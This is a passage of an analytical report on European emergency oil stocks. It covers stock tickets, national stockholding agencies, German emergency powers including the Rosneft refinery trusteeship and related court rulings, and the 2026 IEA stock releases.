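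Belgium stores much of its oil stock abroad, even though it owns the oil. The IEA gives two conflicting accounts, one with roughly 60% of the stock in neighbouring countries and another with roughly 60% in Belgium. The storage capacities it lists support the first. APETRA, the Belgian stockholding agency, rented room for 11.4 million barrels in Belgium and 17.8 million abroad, the latter mostly for crude in German caverns. Belgium therefore depends on its neighbours to let oil out in a crisis. Belgian law reduces this risk for refined products, the most useful part of the stock, by requiring APETRA to keep less than 30% of them abroad.

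The agency, which the 2023 reform renamed ASEVA, may still buy tickets from Belgian and foreign oil companies. Its contracts show what it expects of sellers:

- APETRA's *Framework agreement for Disposition Rights (“tickets”)* (2022) gives the agency the right to buy the reserved fuel if a supply crisis occurs, for the use of industry and consumers.
- Its contracts for replacing stored fuel also contain a ticket clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Ticket Clause in Contracts*. The partner must have full title to the oil it will supply. It has to transfer that title if a crisis breaks out during the contract, or if it fails to perform.

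The replacement contracts indicate that tickets have remained useful since APETRA's early years. When an agency sends ageing fuel out of its tanks, its stock falls until fresh fuel arrives, and a ticket can cover the shortfall.

The 2023 bill removed the statutory minimum of 5,000 tonnes per ticket contract and the statutory time limits for delivering the oil. A seller's deadline now depends on what the agency writes into the contract. This is reasonable while tickets are a small part of the stock, but it would be a weakness if Belgium had to rely on them again.

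### Why other agencies buy few tickets

The Dutch agency, COVA, also limits its use of tickets. It buys them mainly when it is replacing fuel or when its stockholding duty changes from one year to the next. If its duty rose by 100,000 tonnes for a single year, a ticket would let it meet the duty without the risk of buying that much oil and having to sell it at a lower price a year later.

COVA admits companies that meet its requirements to a framework agreement, then invites them to tender for particular contracts. According to COVA's *purchases and sales*, these companies have no obligation to bid. A buyer can therefore get few offers, or only expensive ones, when companies have little oil to spare, which is also when governments are likely to worry about supply.

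The Netherlands plans to rely even more on oil that its agency, COVA, owns. Dutch oil companies now hold part of the national stock, but the government intends to give COVA the whole stockholding duty and expects the new law to take effect in 2028. Companies would then no longer need tickets to meet a duty of their own.

Germany's 10% limit on tickets would let the EBV reserve almost 2 million tonnes of other companies' oil, based on its stock at the end of 2025. If a fifth of those contracts failed in a crisis, the EBV would lack about 2% of its required stock, while a body that covered its whole duty with tickets would lack 20%. The limit keeps the shortfall small, though it doesn't make any single ticket safer.

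Owning oil costs money. In the second quarter of 2026, the Belgian levy was €11.68 per 1,000 litres of gas oil (diesel and heating oil), while Dutch drivers paid €8 per 1,000 litres. The Dutch figure is lower partly because COVA does not yet hold the whole national stock.

### Whether sellers deliver

There is little evidence on how tickets perform in a crisis. According to the European Commission, their extensive use in several member states before the 2009 directive raised doubts about whether the oil would be available. In its 2017 evaluation, the Commission concluded that the directive had improved matters but acknowledged that nobody had tested the system in practice.

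The evaluation therefore relied heavily on opinions. In a public consultation, 80% of respondents said that the directive had made stocks more available, and fewer than 70% said it had made them more physically accessible. The European Commission's *Study in support of the mid-term evaluation of the functioning and implementation* (2016) used two surveys, with 109 and 69 responses, and interviews with 37 representatives of companies, stockholding entities and governments. Many of these people ran the system or had duties under it. Their answers were about emergency stocks in general, so they are weak evidence about tickets.

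Inspections could have provided better evidence, but by 2017 the Commission had not carried out any reviews of its own. It had taken part in IEA reviews of 12 member states.

The large releases of 2022 and 2026 did not settle the question either. The IEA's breakdown of the 2026 pledge did not show tickets separately. France covers part of its stockholding duty with tickets, but the fuel it lent and sold in 2026 came from SAGESS's own stock.

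Countries that lower companies' stockholding duties may never find out whether ticket sellers would hand over the oil, because a company whose duty falls can cancel its ticket.

### What can go wrong, and what protects the buyer

If the seller goes bankrupt, the ticket holder usually has only a claim for money, because it does not own the oil. Its financial loss is small, at $60,000 for three months of fees in the example above, but it also loses a reserve of 100,000 barrels. The directive's immunity from creditors does not protect this oil, because it covers only oil that a state or its central entity owns. Buyers can protect themselves by checking sellers' finances, spreading contracts among several sellers and keeping the terms short. APETRA's requirement of full title also guards against a seller promising oil that belongs to someone else.

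Companies can also promise the same oil twice. Suppose a company has 50,000 tonnes of diesel in a depot and needs 20,000 tonnes for its own duty. If it sells a ticket for 40,000 tonnes, the two promises exceed the stock by 10,000 tonnes, but an inspector who measures the tank will still find the 50,000 tonnes the company reported. The inspector can detect the double promise only by checking a register that lists every claim on the depot.

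Across borders, the matching monthly reports serve this purpose, and they seem to have helped. IEA figures for 2003 and 2004 put the discrepancies between countries' reports at 10% to 20% of all emergency stocks in Europe. The 2016 study found that states were still double-counting between 1% and 6% of stocks held abroad. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the later figures are a share of stocks held abroad rather than of all stocks. If a tenth of all stocks were abroad, for example, 6% of them would be 0.6% of the total.

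A host government might block exports during a fuel shortage at home. The directive forbids this, but legal action against a government would take far longer than the shortage would last. The Commission also found in 2017 that national laws might not fully implement the rules on access to stocks and cross-border delegation. Storing fuel at home is more reliable. Belgium's 30% limit on products held abroad keeps more fuel in the country, and COVA tries to keep its stocks in the Netherlands or close by.

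The hardest case is a seller that has the oil but would rather pay damages than deliver it. Under ordinary contract law, damages usually cover the buyer's extra cost of buying elsewhere. If the ticket lets its holder buy at the market price, that extra cost may be very low. Suppose the holder could have bought 100,000 barrels from the seller at $110 each but has to pay someone else $112. It can claim $200,000. If the seller is a refiner that would lose $10 a barrel in profit by giving up its crude, delivery would cost it $1 million, so it would save $800,000 by breaking the contract.

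A fixed penalty of more than $1 million would remove that advantage. A rule excluding the seller from later tenders would also remove it, if the seller earns enough from tickets for the exclusion to matter. But a refiner earns only $240,000 a year in fees on 100,000 barrels, so it might refuse to sell a ticket with such a large penalty, or demand a much higher fee.

Even a well-designed penalty may fail in a severe shortage, when the buyer cannot find another cargo at any reasonable price. A court could order the seller to deliver, but the case might outlast the crisis. A government that relies on tickets therefore also needs a legal power to order delivery at once.

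## Orders to ration fuel or take over a company, and the limits courts set

A lower stockholding duty lets companies sell more fuel, and a ticket lets its holder buy some, but neither sets who gets fuel in a shortage. Article 20(1) of the Council of the European Union's 2009 directive therefore requires every state to be able to restrict consumption in line with the expected shortage, for example by supplying certain groups of users first.

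Giving some users priority means deeper cuts for the rest. Suppose a country uses 100,000 tonnes of diesel a day and can supply only 90,000. If ambulances, farms and food transport use 20,000 tonnes and keep all of it, everyone else has to cut their use by 12.5%, from 80,000 tonnes to 70,000. If the protected group uses 60,000 tonnes, the cut for everyone else rises to 25%.

Germany faced this problem with gas in 2022. A parliamentary resolution quoted in a Bundestag paper supported giving priority to heating buildings in a shortage. But Germany still got 35% of its gas from Russia, as much as all of its industry used. If industry alone had to make up for the loss of Russian gas, it would have had to stop using gas altogether, so parliament expected savings from buildings too.

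The directive leaves each country to set out in its own law who can give such orders, how long they last and whether companies receive compensation. German law allows the government to ration fuel and to take control of an energy company.

### What the German government can order in a shortage

Germany passed its first law for this purpose on 9 November 1973, during the first oil crisis. According to the text published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the law let the government regulate the production, transport, distribution and use of fuel and set maximum prices. The government used it that month to ban driving on Sundays.

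The 1973 law expired at the end of 1974. Parliament replaced it with a permanent one, the *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1974), usually called the Energy Security Act. The government justified the new law by the country's heavy dependence on imported oil and gas (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, 1974).

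The Act leaves most of the detail to ordinances, which the government can issue when a crisis comes. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Handlungsspielräume von Bund und Ländern bei Energieversorgungskrisen* (2026), a research paper written for a member of parliament, sets out the conditions:

1. The energy supply is in immediate danger or already disrupted. The cause no longer matters, whereas the 1973 law covered only problems with oil and gas imports.
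2. The ordinance serves vital needs. These are the basic energy needs of households and companies, public services, and Germany's European and international obligations.
3. The market cannot solve the problem, or cannot do so in time or at a proportionate cost.

An ordinance can then regulate every stage from production to consumption:

- how companies produce, transport, store, distribute and deliver any form of energy, and who may buy and use it;
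- how much energy companies must keep in stock and how much users must save;
- what companies must record and report about quantities and prices;
- where, when and how fast people may drive, and who may drive at all.

The list includes delivery, so an ordinance could probably require an oil company to take fuel to a hospital, which the government cannot order under the law on stock releases.

The federal government issues these ordinances, but once supply is disrupted it can transfer the power to the economics ministry. An ordinance normally needs the Bundesrat's consent, unless the danger has already arisen and the ordinance lasts no more than six months. A similar exception applies to stock releases. Extending an ordinance always requires consent. For oil, the export control office carries out most of the orders, while the customs administration would monitor any rationing of heating oil.

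The measures must also be proportionate. In German law, this means that they can achieve their purpose, no milder measure would achieve it equally well, and the burden is reasonable given the benefit.

The Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, has separate sections on compensation and hardship relief. Under the Act, neither an objection nor a lawsuit suspends an order, so a company must comply even while it contests the order.

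These conditions make rationing harder to order than a stock release. In June 2026 the economics ministry was insisting that Germany had enough energy, so it could hardly have rationed fuel for domestic reasons. The Energy Security Act separately allows ordinances to fulfil obligations to the IEA, but the agency had asked its members for oil, not for cuts in consumption.

### Emergency powers in Britain and Austria

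Ministers can use Britain's strongest powers, under the Energy Act 1976, only after an Order in Council, a formal decision that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. The grounds for an Order are an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, or the need to meet international obligations. The Secretary of State can then direct individual companies on how they produce, supply and use fuel. This may suit a case where one supplier refuses to deliver, because the minister can direct that supplier without first writing rules for the whole market.

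Austria's rationing law, the *Energielenkungsgesetz 2012* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2013), allows the state to direct the fuel supply in an emergency. The version on the legal website JUSLINE has sections on production, fuel use, traffic limits and reporting duties, much like the German Act. It also has sections on the state's rights to take control of fuel and seize it, and on compensation for financial losses.

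### Taking control of an energy company

In 2022 and 2023 the German parliament added a chapter of stronger measures to the Energy Security Act. The government can use them before supply is in immediate danger, because they have their own conditions:

| Measure | When the state may use it | What happens to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship (section 17) | There is a concrete danger that the company will not fulfil its role in energy supply, and security of supply is at risk | Loses its votes for up to six months at a time but keeps its shares |
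| Capital measures (section 17a) | A company in trusteeship could not otherwise keep operating | May lose its stake if the state changes the company's capital |
| Transfer of assets (section 17b) | Supply requires it and trusteeship is not enough | Keeps its shares, but the company gives up the assets |
| Expropriation (section 18) | Supply requires it and trusteeship is not enough | Loses its shares and receives their market value |

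Trusteeship applies only to companies that operate critical energy infrastructure. For a refinery, the threshold in 2022 was 420,000 tonnes of fuel a year. A new definition entered the Act in March 2026, but the old wording still applies until an ordinance fills in the details, according to Lexmea's *§ 31a EnSiG*.

A trustee from the federal administration votes in place of the shareholders. The trustee can dismiss and appoint managers, give them instructions and block them from disposing of the company's property. The trustee must keep the company running in line with the company's importance for the energy supply, so the government could not use section 17 to shut a company down. The ministry can extend a trusteeship by up to six months at a time, according to TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*.

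If the state expropriates a company's shares, they must go to the federal development bank KfW or another publicly owned body. The state must sell the shares again when the security of supply allows it. The new owner pays the compensation if it agreed to the expropriation beforehand; otherwise, the federal government pays. According to a document published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the budget sets no money aside for this because nobody can predict when an expropriation will happen or how much it will cost.

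One power in the chapter lets the state expropriate movable goods, rather than companies, when they are needed to build gas pipelines. These goods are chiefly the pipes, and the state can take them only after the intended recipient has seriously tried to buy them and failed.

The federal government first used section 17 in June 2022 for Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom. In November it used capital measures to become the sole owner. This went further than taking temporary control, although the ministry had not used its power to expropriate.

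### How Germany took control of Rosneft's subsidiaries

The second case concerned the Russian state oil company Rosneft, which accounted for about 12% of Germany's refining capacity, according to DW's *German court upholds Russian Rosneft subsidiary takeover* (2023). Two subsidiaries, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing, had stakes in three refineries. The one at Schwedt processed Russian crude from the Druzhba pipeline and supplied north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport.

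The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) set out the facts in its judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*. On 23 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rosneft Deutschland asked the economics ministry for help. Its main bank and other partners were refusing to work with it, even where EU sanctions allowed them to, and it feared insolvency. The ministry wrote a letter explaining that the sanctions did not cover the German subsidiaries. When the company later asked for another letter, the ministry did not provide one and considered a trusteeship instead.

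In July the company's managers warned that Russia might retaliate if the ministry went ahead. In August the ministry received signs that the parent company was trying to take money out of Germany:

- The parent asked for earlier payment for its crude, which it said would ensure uninterrupted deliveries. The court later read this as a threat to interrupt them.
- Employees had received three months' salary in advance, with notice that no more would follow during that time.
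- By the end of the month, reports spoke of advance payments for up to half a year of crude. At about €300 million a month, these would have taken €1.8 billion, all the cash that Rosneft Deutschland had.

On 14 September the ministry ordered a trusteeship until 15 March 2023, with the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for electricity and gas, as trustee. It gave two main reasons. First, the refusal of banks, insurers and other partners to deal with the companies could stop them from operating. According to The Moscow Times (2022), the ministry mentioned suppliers, insurers and IT companies. Second, Schwedt had to prepare to run without Russian crude by finding new suppliers and upgrading the pipeline from the port of Rostock, and the ministry did not expect Rosneft to do so.

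The ministry published the order on 16 September. Rosneft still owned the subsidiaries, but it could no longer vote on their affairs or instruct their managers. The managers needed the agency's approval to dispose of company property. The subsidiaries had to pay for the trusteeship.

The ministry could change who controlled the companies within two days, but it could not make foreign banks and suppliers trust them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* reports that the sanctions and the companies' ties to Russia caused considerable delays in settling the remaining contracts.

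### Why the court upheld the trusteeship

Rosneft called the order a "forced expropriation", according to Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023). Its companies sued on 13 October. By February 2023 the trustee could instruct the managers of the two German subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries withdrew from the case that month. The shareholders in Luxembourg and Moscow were the only remaining claimants.

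The Federal Administrative Court ruled against them on 14 March 2023, one day before the order was due to expire. It is the only court that hears such cases, so there is no ordinary appeal. The case took five months, which is fast for one with several days of witness evidence. Even so, a win would have come too late to restore Rosneft's control during the period the order covered.

The claimants complained that the ministry had not given them a hearing before it acted. The court agreed that the earlier talks were no substitute, since the ministry had not announced a specific order and had spoken only to the subsidiary. But German law allows an authority to skip the hearing if even a very short one would probably make its action come too late. The court applied this exception strictly and found that it was met, because Rosneft, if warned, could have used the time to empty the companies' accounts.

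The claimants also argued that section 17 was too vague. The court found that the section clearly defines which companies the ministry can take over, and that its other terms come mostly from the law on preventing dangers, which the courts have long interpreted. It thought nobody could demand more precision because threats to the energy supply take so many forms.

Much of the case was about whether the danger was real. Rosneft argued that its subsidiaries were still doing their job in September 2022 and had only a few difficult partners. The court asked what a sensible official could have concluded from the information available at the time. It explained that even a low probability of failure was enough because a secure energy supply is so important (Bundesverwaltungsgericht press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig*, 2023). The companies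 had also made too few preparations for an interruption in Russian crude supplies.

The court considered several milder measures:

- A letter to business partners had not worked well enough.
- Conditions imposed on the companies would not have reassured the banks and insurers, and would have made it harder to find other crude.
- The emergency stocks of the EBV, Germany's public stockholding corporation, were for unforeseen shortages.

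The ministry could therefore take over a company even though Germany had oil in reserve. The court's view makes sense because stocks can cover a gap in deliveries but cannot replace a large refinery for long.

Rosneft also accused the ministry of using the trusteeship to impose a ban on Russian crude without a legal basis. The court pointed out that officials had discussed a trusteeship more than two months before the EU agreed its sixth package of sanctions. They ordered it only when they feared that Rosneft would withdraw its money.

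The court held that the order did not expropriate anyone. Rosneft kept its shares and could sell them, and the trustee could dispose of the subsidiaries' assets only to preserve their value. The order temporarily restricted how the owner could use its property, and the importance of heating, ambulances and fire services justified this without compensation. The court reached the same result under the investment treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union.

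This argument relies heavily on the short time limit. The ministry later extended the trusteeship, and the owners sued again. The longer a state keeps control, the less convincing it is to say that the owner has lost nothing that requires compensation.

### The German importers who challenged their stock duty

Unlike trusteeship, which targets one company, a stockholding duty applies to many at once. A German law of 9 September 1965 required refiners and importers to hold oil at their own expense. Four importers challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 16 March 1971 in the leading German case on stockholding.

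Importers had to hold 45 days' worth of the previous year's imports, and refiners 65 days' worth of their production. The extra 20 days reflected the crude that refineries kept for their own operations, which they could count towards the duty. An importer that had brought in 100,000 tonnes of heating oil the year before needed about 12,300 tonnes in its tanks all year round. The law phased in the importers' duty, starting at 9 days' worth of stock in 1966 and adding 9 days each year until it reached 45 in 1970.

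The complainants belonged to a group of about 20 independent importers. They sold mainly to wholesalers and large customers straight from the port, so they owned little storage and did most of their trade in winter. They had to rent tanks and borrow money to fill them, and they said competition from refiners prevented them from raising prices. The government replied that they could pass on the cost like everyone else.

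The court held that the constitution allows the state, in principle, to make private companies carry out this public task without paying them, and that companies have no general constitutional right to compensation. Their basic rights limit what the state can require, above all the freedom to pursue an occupation and equality before the law.

It then examined the duty in three steps:

1. **Purpose.** Germany imported about 90% of its oil, so parliament could reasonably fear an interruption. It did not have to wait and see whether the oil industry would cope on its own. The law also had a second aim, which was to make heating oil more expensive and so protect German coal mines. The court accepted this too.
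2. **Necessity.** An alternative would count against the law only if it was clearly just as effective and restricted companies less. The importers had suggested stocks of crude alone, but finished fuel can reach customers at once. They had also suggested lower stocks in summer, but a summer crisis could set off panic buying.
3. **Burden.** Security of supply was so important that the duty was reasonable for oil importers as a group.

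The court also rejected having the state hold the entire stock. It thought this would involve the government directly in the energy market, and noted that no country in western Europe did so. Parliament created the EBV seven years later, so the court had decided only that the constitution did not require a public stock.

The importers won on a narrower point. The law treated independent importers like other companies, even though the cost of the stockholding duty seriously weakened their ability to compete. It offered relief if imports fell sharply or an unavoidable event made the duty too hard to meet, but not if the burden came from the structure of their business. The court found that this gap violated occupational freedom and equality. It left the duty in place and ordered the state to repay a quarter of the importers' legal costs.

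The government proposed a solution two years after the court's ruling, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über Mindestvorräte an Erdölerzeugnissen* (1973). A Bundestag committee was still reporting on the bill in March 1975, four years after the court had found that the independent importers were due relief.

### The Austrian storage contract

Oil importers in Austria challenged a more specific command, a law that required them to hold stocks and to sign a contract with a particular storage company for part of them. The company had official approval and a federal guarantee. According to the decision on JUSLINE, the importers could go straight to the Constitutional Court because the law itself forced them to sign.

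In 1989 the court struck down the duty to use that company, finding that it violated equality and property rights. It did not object to the stockholding duty itself. In a summary also published by JUSLINE, the court said that a secure energy supply was an aim in the public interest and that the stockholding duty affected all importers equally.

The 2009 directive similarly lets states make companies delegate part of their duty to hold oil stocks to a central stockholding entity. But it caps the entity's charges, so companies don't have to pay whatever price the only supplier demands.

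### Where the governments won and lost

In both German cases, the judges gave the state wide discretion to decide whether a danger existed and how to respond. The Constitutional Court would have rejected parliament's forecast only if it had been plainly wrong, and the Administrative Court accepted a low probability of harm.

The government still has to show its evidence. In the Rosneft case, the ministry could produce the warnings it had received and a memo of 1 September in which officials had weighed whether to hold a hearing. In the later case about the extension, the court ordered the government to hand over a report and parts of another without redactions (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung*, 2023). One of the reports covered the use of rail tank cars to make up for lower output at Schwedt and another refinery. If trains could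 have replaced the lost fuel, the case for keeping control of the company would have been weaker.

The governments lost their cases over who had to bear the burden and how. A general duty can be lawful for an industry as a whole and still be unfair to a few small companies in it, so the law needs a way to grant them relief. This is less of a problem with an order to a single company, because the authority can take that company's circumstances into account. The court in the Rosneft case noted that a German company in the same position would have had to accept the same order.

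EU law also limits what a government can do when energy is scarce. The treaties allow exceptions for war and serious internal disturbances, but the Deutscher Bundestag paper concludes that high prices and supply shortages would normally not qualify. Governments must also consider how their energy measures affect other member states, and the EU Court of Justice treats this duty of solidarity as legally enforceable. If a state rationing fuel at home refused to release its neighbours' oil from its depots, it would risk breaching both this duty and Article 5 of the directive, which forbids it to obstruct those stocks.

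## What the national designs share and where they differ

For the oil releases of 2026, European governments allowed emergency stocks to fall, and private companies then decided how much oil to buy, borrow or sell. This was a much milder use of power than rationing fuel or taking over a refinery, which a German minister can do. The national designs differ mainly in who holds the oil while the companies decide.

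| Design | Who owns the oil | Who pays | Who can order a release | What must still happen | What the state can do to a company that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public corporation (Germany) | The EBV, which may cover up to 10% of its duty with other companies' oil | Importers and refiners, through a levy | The economics ministry, with the Bundesrat's consent if the release lasts over six months | Companies buy the oil and collect it | Nothing under the stocks law, but the EBV can offer the oil to others |
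| Distributors' joint company (France) | SAGESS owns most of it, and some companies hold part of their own duty | Distributors, through a charge | The energy directorate | Distributors ask for a loan or buy the oil | Nothing if it declines SAGESS's oil, but the directorate can order it to release its own emergency stock |
| Split duty (Spain) | CORES has at least 42 of the 92 days, and companies have the rest | Companies, through their own stocks and a fee to CORES | The cabinet | Companies sell what they no longer have to hold | The cabinet can put its stock under CORES's direct control |
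| Company duty (Britain and Sweden) | Companies | Companies | The Secretary of State in Britain, the government in Sweden | Companies sell what they no longer have to hold | Nothing under the stocks law, but British ministers can direct supplies after an Order in Council |
| Ticket | The seller, until the buyer uses its right | The buyer, first a fee and then the price of the oil | The buyer, once there is a supply crisis | The buyer pays and the seller delivers | The buyer can claim damages or ask a court to order delivery |

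If a company declines oil from the EBV or SAGESS, the oil stays available to the government, which can offer it to someone else or improve the terms, as France did in October 2026 by cutting the price. If a Spanish, British or Swedish company does nothing after its stockholding duty falls, the oil stays in the company's own tanks.

### How the EU states divide

The European Commission's 2017 evaluation counted 23 central stockholding entities across the EU's 28 member states at the time. Britain, which has since left, had none, so if no country has set up or closed one since, 23 of today's 27 members have a central entity and Sweden is one of the four that do not. The central entity holds all of the country's emergency stocks in Germany and Belgium, but only part of them in Spain and the Netherlands.

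Governments have been moving towards central entities. Five states changed their system when they transposed the 2009 directive, including two that went from company duties to a mixed system and two that went from a mixed system to a central entity. Central entities' share of EU emergency stocks rose from 49% to 55% between January 2013 and December 2014. The Dutch plan to give COVA the whole national duty would continue this trend.

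There is no equally broad count for 2026, but the country plans that the IEA published in March record which stocks most EU governments intended to use:

| Source of the pledged oil | EU states | Million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Public stocks | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland | 33.4 |
| Company stocks | Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden | 33.9 |
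| No breakdown yet | Belgium, Finland, France, Greece, Latvia, Netherlands | 24.4 |

The total of 91.7 million barrels is a little over a fifth of the IEA's 426 million. This agrees with the Commission's estimate of about 20%, given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission calls on Member States to coordinate measures to ensure oil security*.

The table is only a rough guide to national systems, because a government with both kinds of stock can choose which to use. Spain appears under company stocks even though CORES holds almost half of Spain's reserve. Slovakia and the six EU states outside the IEA (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Romania and Slovenia) do not appear.

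### Barrels pledged, released and still due

According to the IEA's November report, 349 million barrels had been released and another 71 million were due by the end of February 2027, mostly from government stocks. Al Bayan (2026) reports that about 37 million of those 71 million were to come from the American strategic reserve and 33 million from Europe. The 71 million included about 15 million barrels of diesel, almost all from France and Germany.

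This would bring the total to about 420 million barrels, compared with 399 million barrels of public and company stocks in the March plans. The difference is plausible because some members have released more than they pledged, as the IEA acknowledged in The National's *IEA oil supply pledge to exceed target* (2026).

In October the agency promised to speed up the release. But 71 million barrels over three and a half months is about 20 million a month, less than half the average since March. The promise therefore kept the release from dwindling but did not restore its earlier pace. Much of the oil will also arrive late, since the same November report forecast that world supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026 (Lawler, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). Diesel remained scarce, so the French and German barrels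 are still useful.

Even so, the 2026 release was faster than the one in 2022. IEA members pledged 182.7 million barrels in 2022 and had supplied the "vast majority" by the end of October, eight months after the first decision, according to Platts' *IEA’s collective oil stock release remains active, no plans for extra release* (2022). In 2026 they supplied almost twice as much in about the same time.

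On 29 October, twelve EU states promised to release 42.6 million barrels by the end of January 2027, including 20.5 million of diesel. AFP (2026) named them as Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Antena 3 (2026) reported that the text Euronews saw listed the same states except Latvia. Antena 3 also linked the 42.6 million barrels to the March action.

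The same twelve states had pledged 58.1 million barrels in March. If the 42.6 million was the part of that pledge they had not yet released, they had released only about a quarter of it in more than seven months, while IEA members as a whole had released about four fifths of theirs. That probably understates the twelve states' releases. Some of the 42.6 million may be additional to the March pledge, and some may have reached the market in October, since the IEA's November schedule listed only 33 million barrels still to come from all of Europe.

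The signatories also asked the Commission to collect monthly data on how much of each product each country releases and when. These data would make the national systems much easier to compare, provided governments report what companies sell and not just how far they have lowered the duty.

### Does public ownership make a release surer?

Governments that own their oil stocks can prove that they released them. IFRF's *IEA June 2026 Oil market report* (2026) reported that government stocks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fallen by 163 million barrels since the start of the war, to their lowest level since December 1990. The American reserve fell from 415.4 million barrels on 20 March to 270.5 million on 27 November, according to Libnanews' *Petróleo* (2026). That drop of about 145 million barrels is 84% of what the United States had pledged. Governments have also published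 their cuts in companies' legal duty to hold oil, but no comparable record of how much of that oil was sold.

Governments seem to have treated their own stocks and companies' stocks about equally in their pledge. Before the release, IEA members had more than 1.2 billion barrels of public stocks and 600 million barrels of company stocks held under obligation, according to Dawn's *IEA members hold 1.2 billion barrels of emergency oil stocks* (2026). In March they pledged about 23% of the public stocks and 20% of the company stocks.

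The IEA's figures even suggest that company stocks reached the market sooner. By November, on a simple comparison with the March plans, companies had supplied more than 90% of their share and governments less than 80%. Besides the doubt about whether companies actually sold the oil, this comparison has a problem with its categories, because the IEA appears to have counted French oil in two ways:

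1. The March plans contained 280 million barrels of public stocks. Countries that gave a breakdown account for 261 million of these.
2. An earlier regional table from the IEA implies that South Korea was to supply another 11 million from public stocks.
3. This leaves fewer than 8 million for the six EU states without a breakdown.
4. France pledged 14.6 million, so the IEA must have counted at least 7 million of its barrels as company stocks, and probably all of them.

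In November, however, the agency described the French diesel as government stock. Either label is defensible, since distributors own SAGESS but only the state can order it to release oil. If France's whole pledge counts as public stock, the companies' share falls to about 90% and the governments' rises to about 80%. The remaining doubts about company sales could explain a gap that small.

Belgium shows that public ownership of oil stocks does not make a government willing to release them. Its central agency manages all the national stocks, so the government did not need companies to give up their own. But the energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, argued that the stocks were meant to guarantee supply, not to control prices. Belgium did not agree until 3 November to release 35,000 tonnes of diesel, or about 260,000 barrels, according to Oil Review's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного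 пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026). That is nearly all of its March pledge of 0.3 million barrels. Hungary, which has fewer people than Belgium, had pledged 6.1 million barrels from its public stocks.

Ownership also does not guarantee that anyone will take the oil, as Germany found when it offered crude to refiners whose tanks were already well filled. The United States instead lent crude to companies in return for a larger amount later. Libnanews reported that companies had promised to return 216 million barrels from early 2027, including a premium of 44 million, or about 126 barrels for every 100 borrowed.

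A company that borrowed 100 barrels and sold them at $96 each, roughly the price of Brent crude in mid-November, would receive $9,600. It would profit if it could later buy the 126 barrels it owed for less than about $76 each. Companies that expected prices to fall by more than a fifth had a good reason to borrow. French distributors, who normally had to return borrowed fuel within a month, had much less to gain.

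Public ownership of stocks makes it more certain that a government can offer oil and that outsiders can check the result. How much companies take then depends heavily on the terms of the offer. The government can change those terms without ordering any company to act, which is an advantage over lowering the amount companies must hold and waiting for them to release oil.

### Do company duties cost less?

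The 2017 evaluation does not show how storage costs differ between central entities and company duties. Only Belgium, Cyprus, Germany and the Netherlands supplied data on these costs for the supporting study, and all four have a central entity, so the study could not compare them with a state that relied only on company duties. The European Commission noted that companies and public bodies were reluctant to share details. In its public consultation, 48% of respondents called the costs of the directive high or very high and 8% called them low, but these answers do not distinguish between systems.

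The national figures seem to contradict the claim. The study behind Britain's forecast estimated the full yearly cost of the British company duty at about £47 a tonne, compared with about €15 for the EBV and €37 for SAGESS. Company duties look cheap only in the later British estimate, which relied on ticket prices.

These figures do not measure the same thing, however, and part of the difference comes from when each body bought its oil. A company that buys oil at €600 a tonne with a loan at 4% pays €24 a year in interest on each tonne. The EBV owes only about €107 for each tonne in its stock, so at the same rate it would pay about €4. A new public agency that had to buy its oil today would not have this advantage.

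Storage costs also depend on the type of oil. According to the evaluation, storing refined products costs on average 25% more than storing crude, so a country that stores mostly diesel will have higher storage costs whoever owns the stocks.

Company duties save money when companies can count oil they would have held anyway, but much of the apparent saving comes from buying less extra security. A refiner with 50,000 tonnes of working stock could meet a duty of 60,000 tonnes by adding only 10,000, so the country would have only 10,000 tonnes more than without the duty. Before the 2009 directive, the counting of working stock was one of the Commission's reasons for doubting that the stocks would be available in a crisis.

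Requiring companies to hold stocks can also keep the cost off the government's books, which mattered a great deal to British ministers, but it does not reduce the cost.

### Does the form of the legal order decide the speed?

The type of order explains little of the difference in speed between countries. In March 2026 Germany let a public corporation sell oil and Spain reduced the stocks that private companies must hold, yet the two orders took effect eight and nine days after the IEA decision. Sweden used much the same method as Spain but took 22 days, and Belgium took almost eight months to agree to release oil from its public stocks. Spain also took far longer to approve its second release of 2022 than its first, although the legal method was the same.

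Legal form had its clearest effect in Germany in October, when the longer release needed the Bundesrat's consent and took 12 more days to authorise than the March release. But the small quantity the government authorised in March delayed the German oil far more than the procedure did.

Some governments may have been slow because they saw no shortage at home. *EU says energy secure for now but flags jet fuel reliance risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports that in the spring of 2026 senior EU and national officials judged crude supplies to refineries stable and saw no need for further releases, though they worried about Europe's reliance on imported jet fuel. Even in late October, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, did not expect a supply problem as such.

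The pressure to release more came largely from abroad. The Brussels Times' *International Energy Agency urges extra diesel release* (2026) reports that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, urged all members, including those that had already met their pledges, to consider releasing more diesel. So a country's delay in 2026 is weak evidence of how fast it would act if its own filling stations were running out of fuel.

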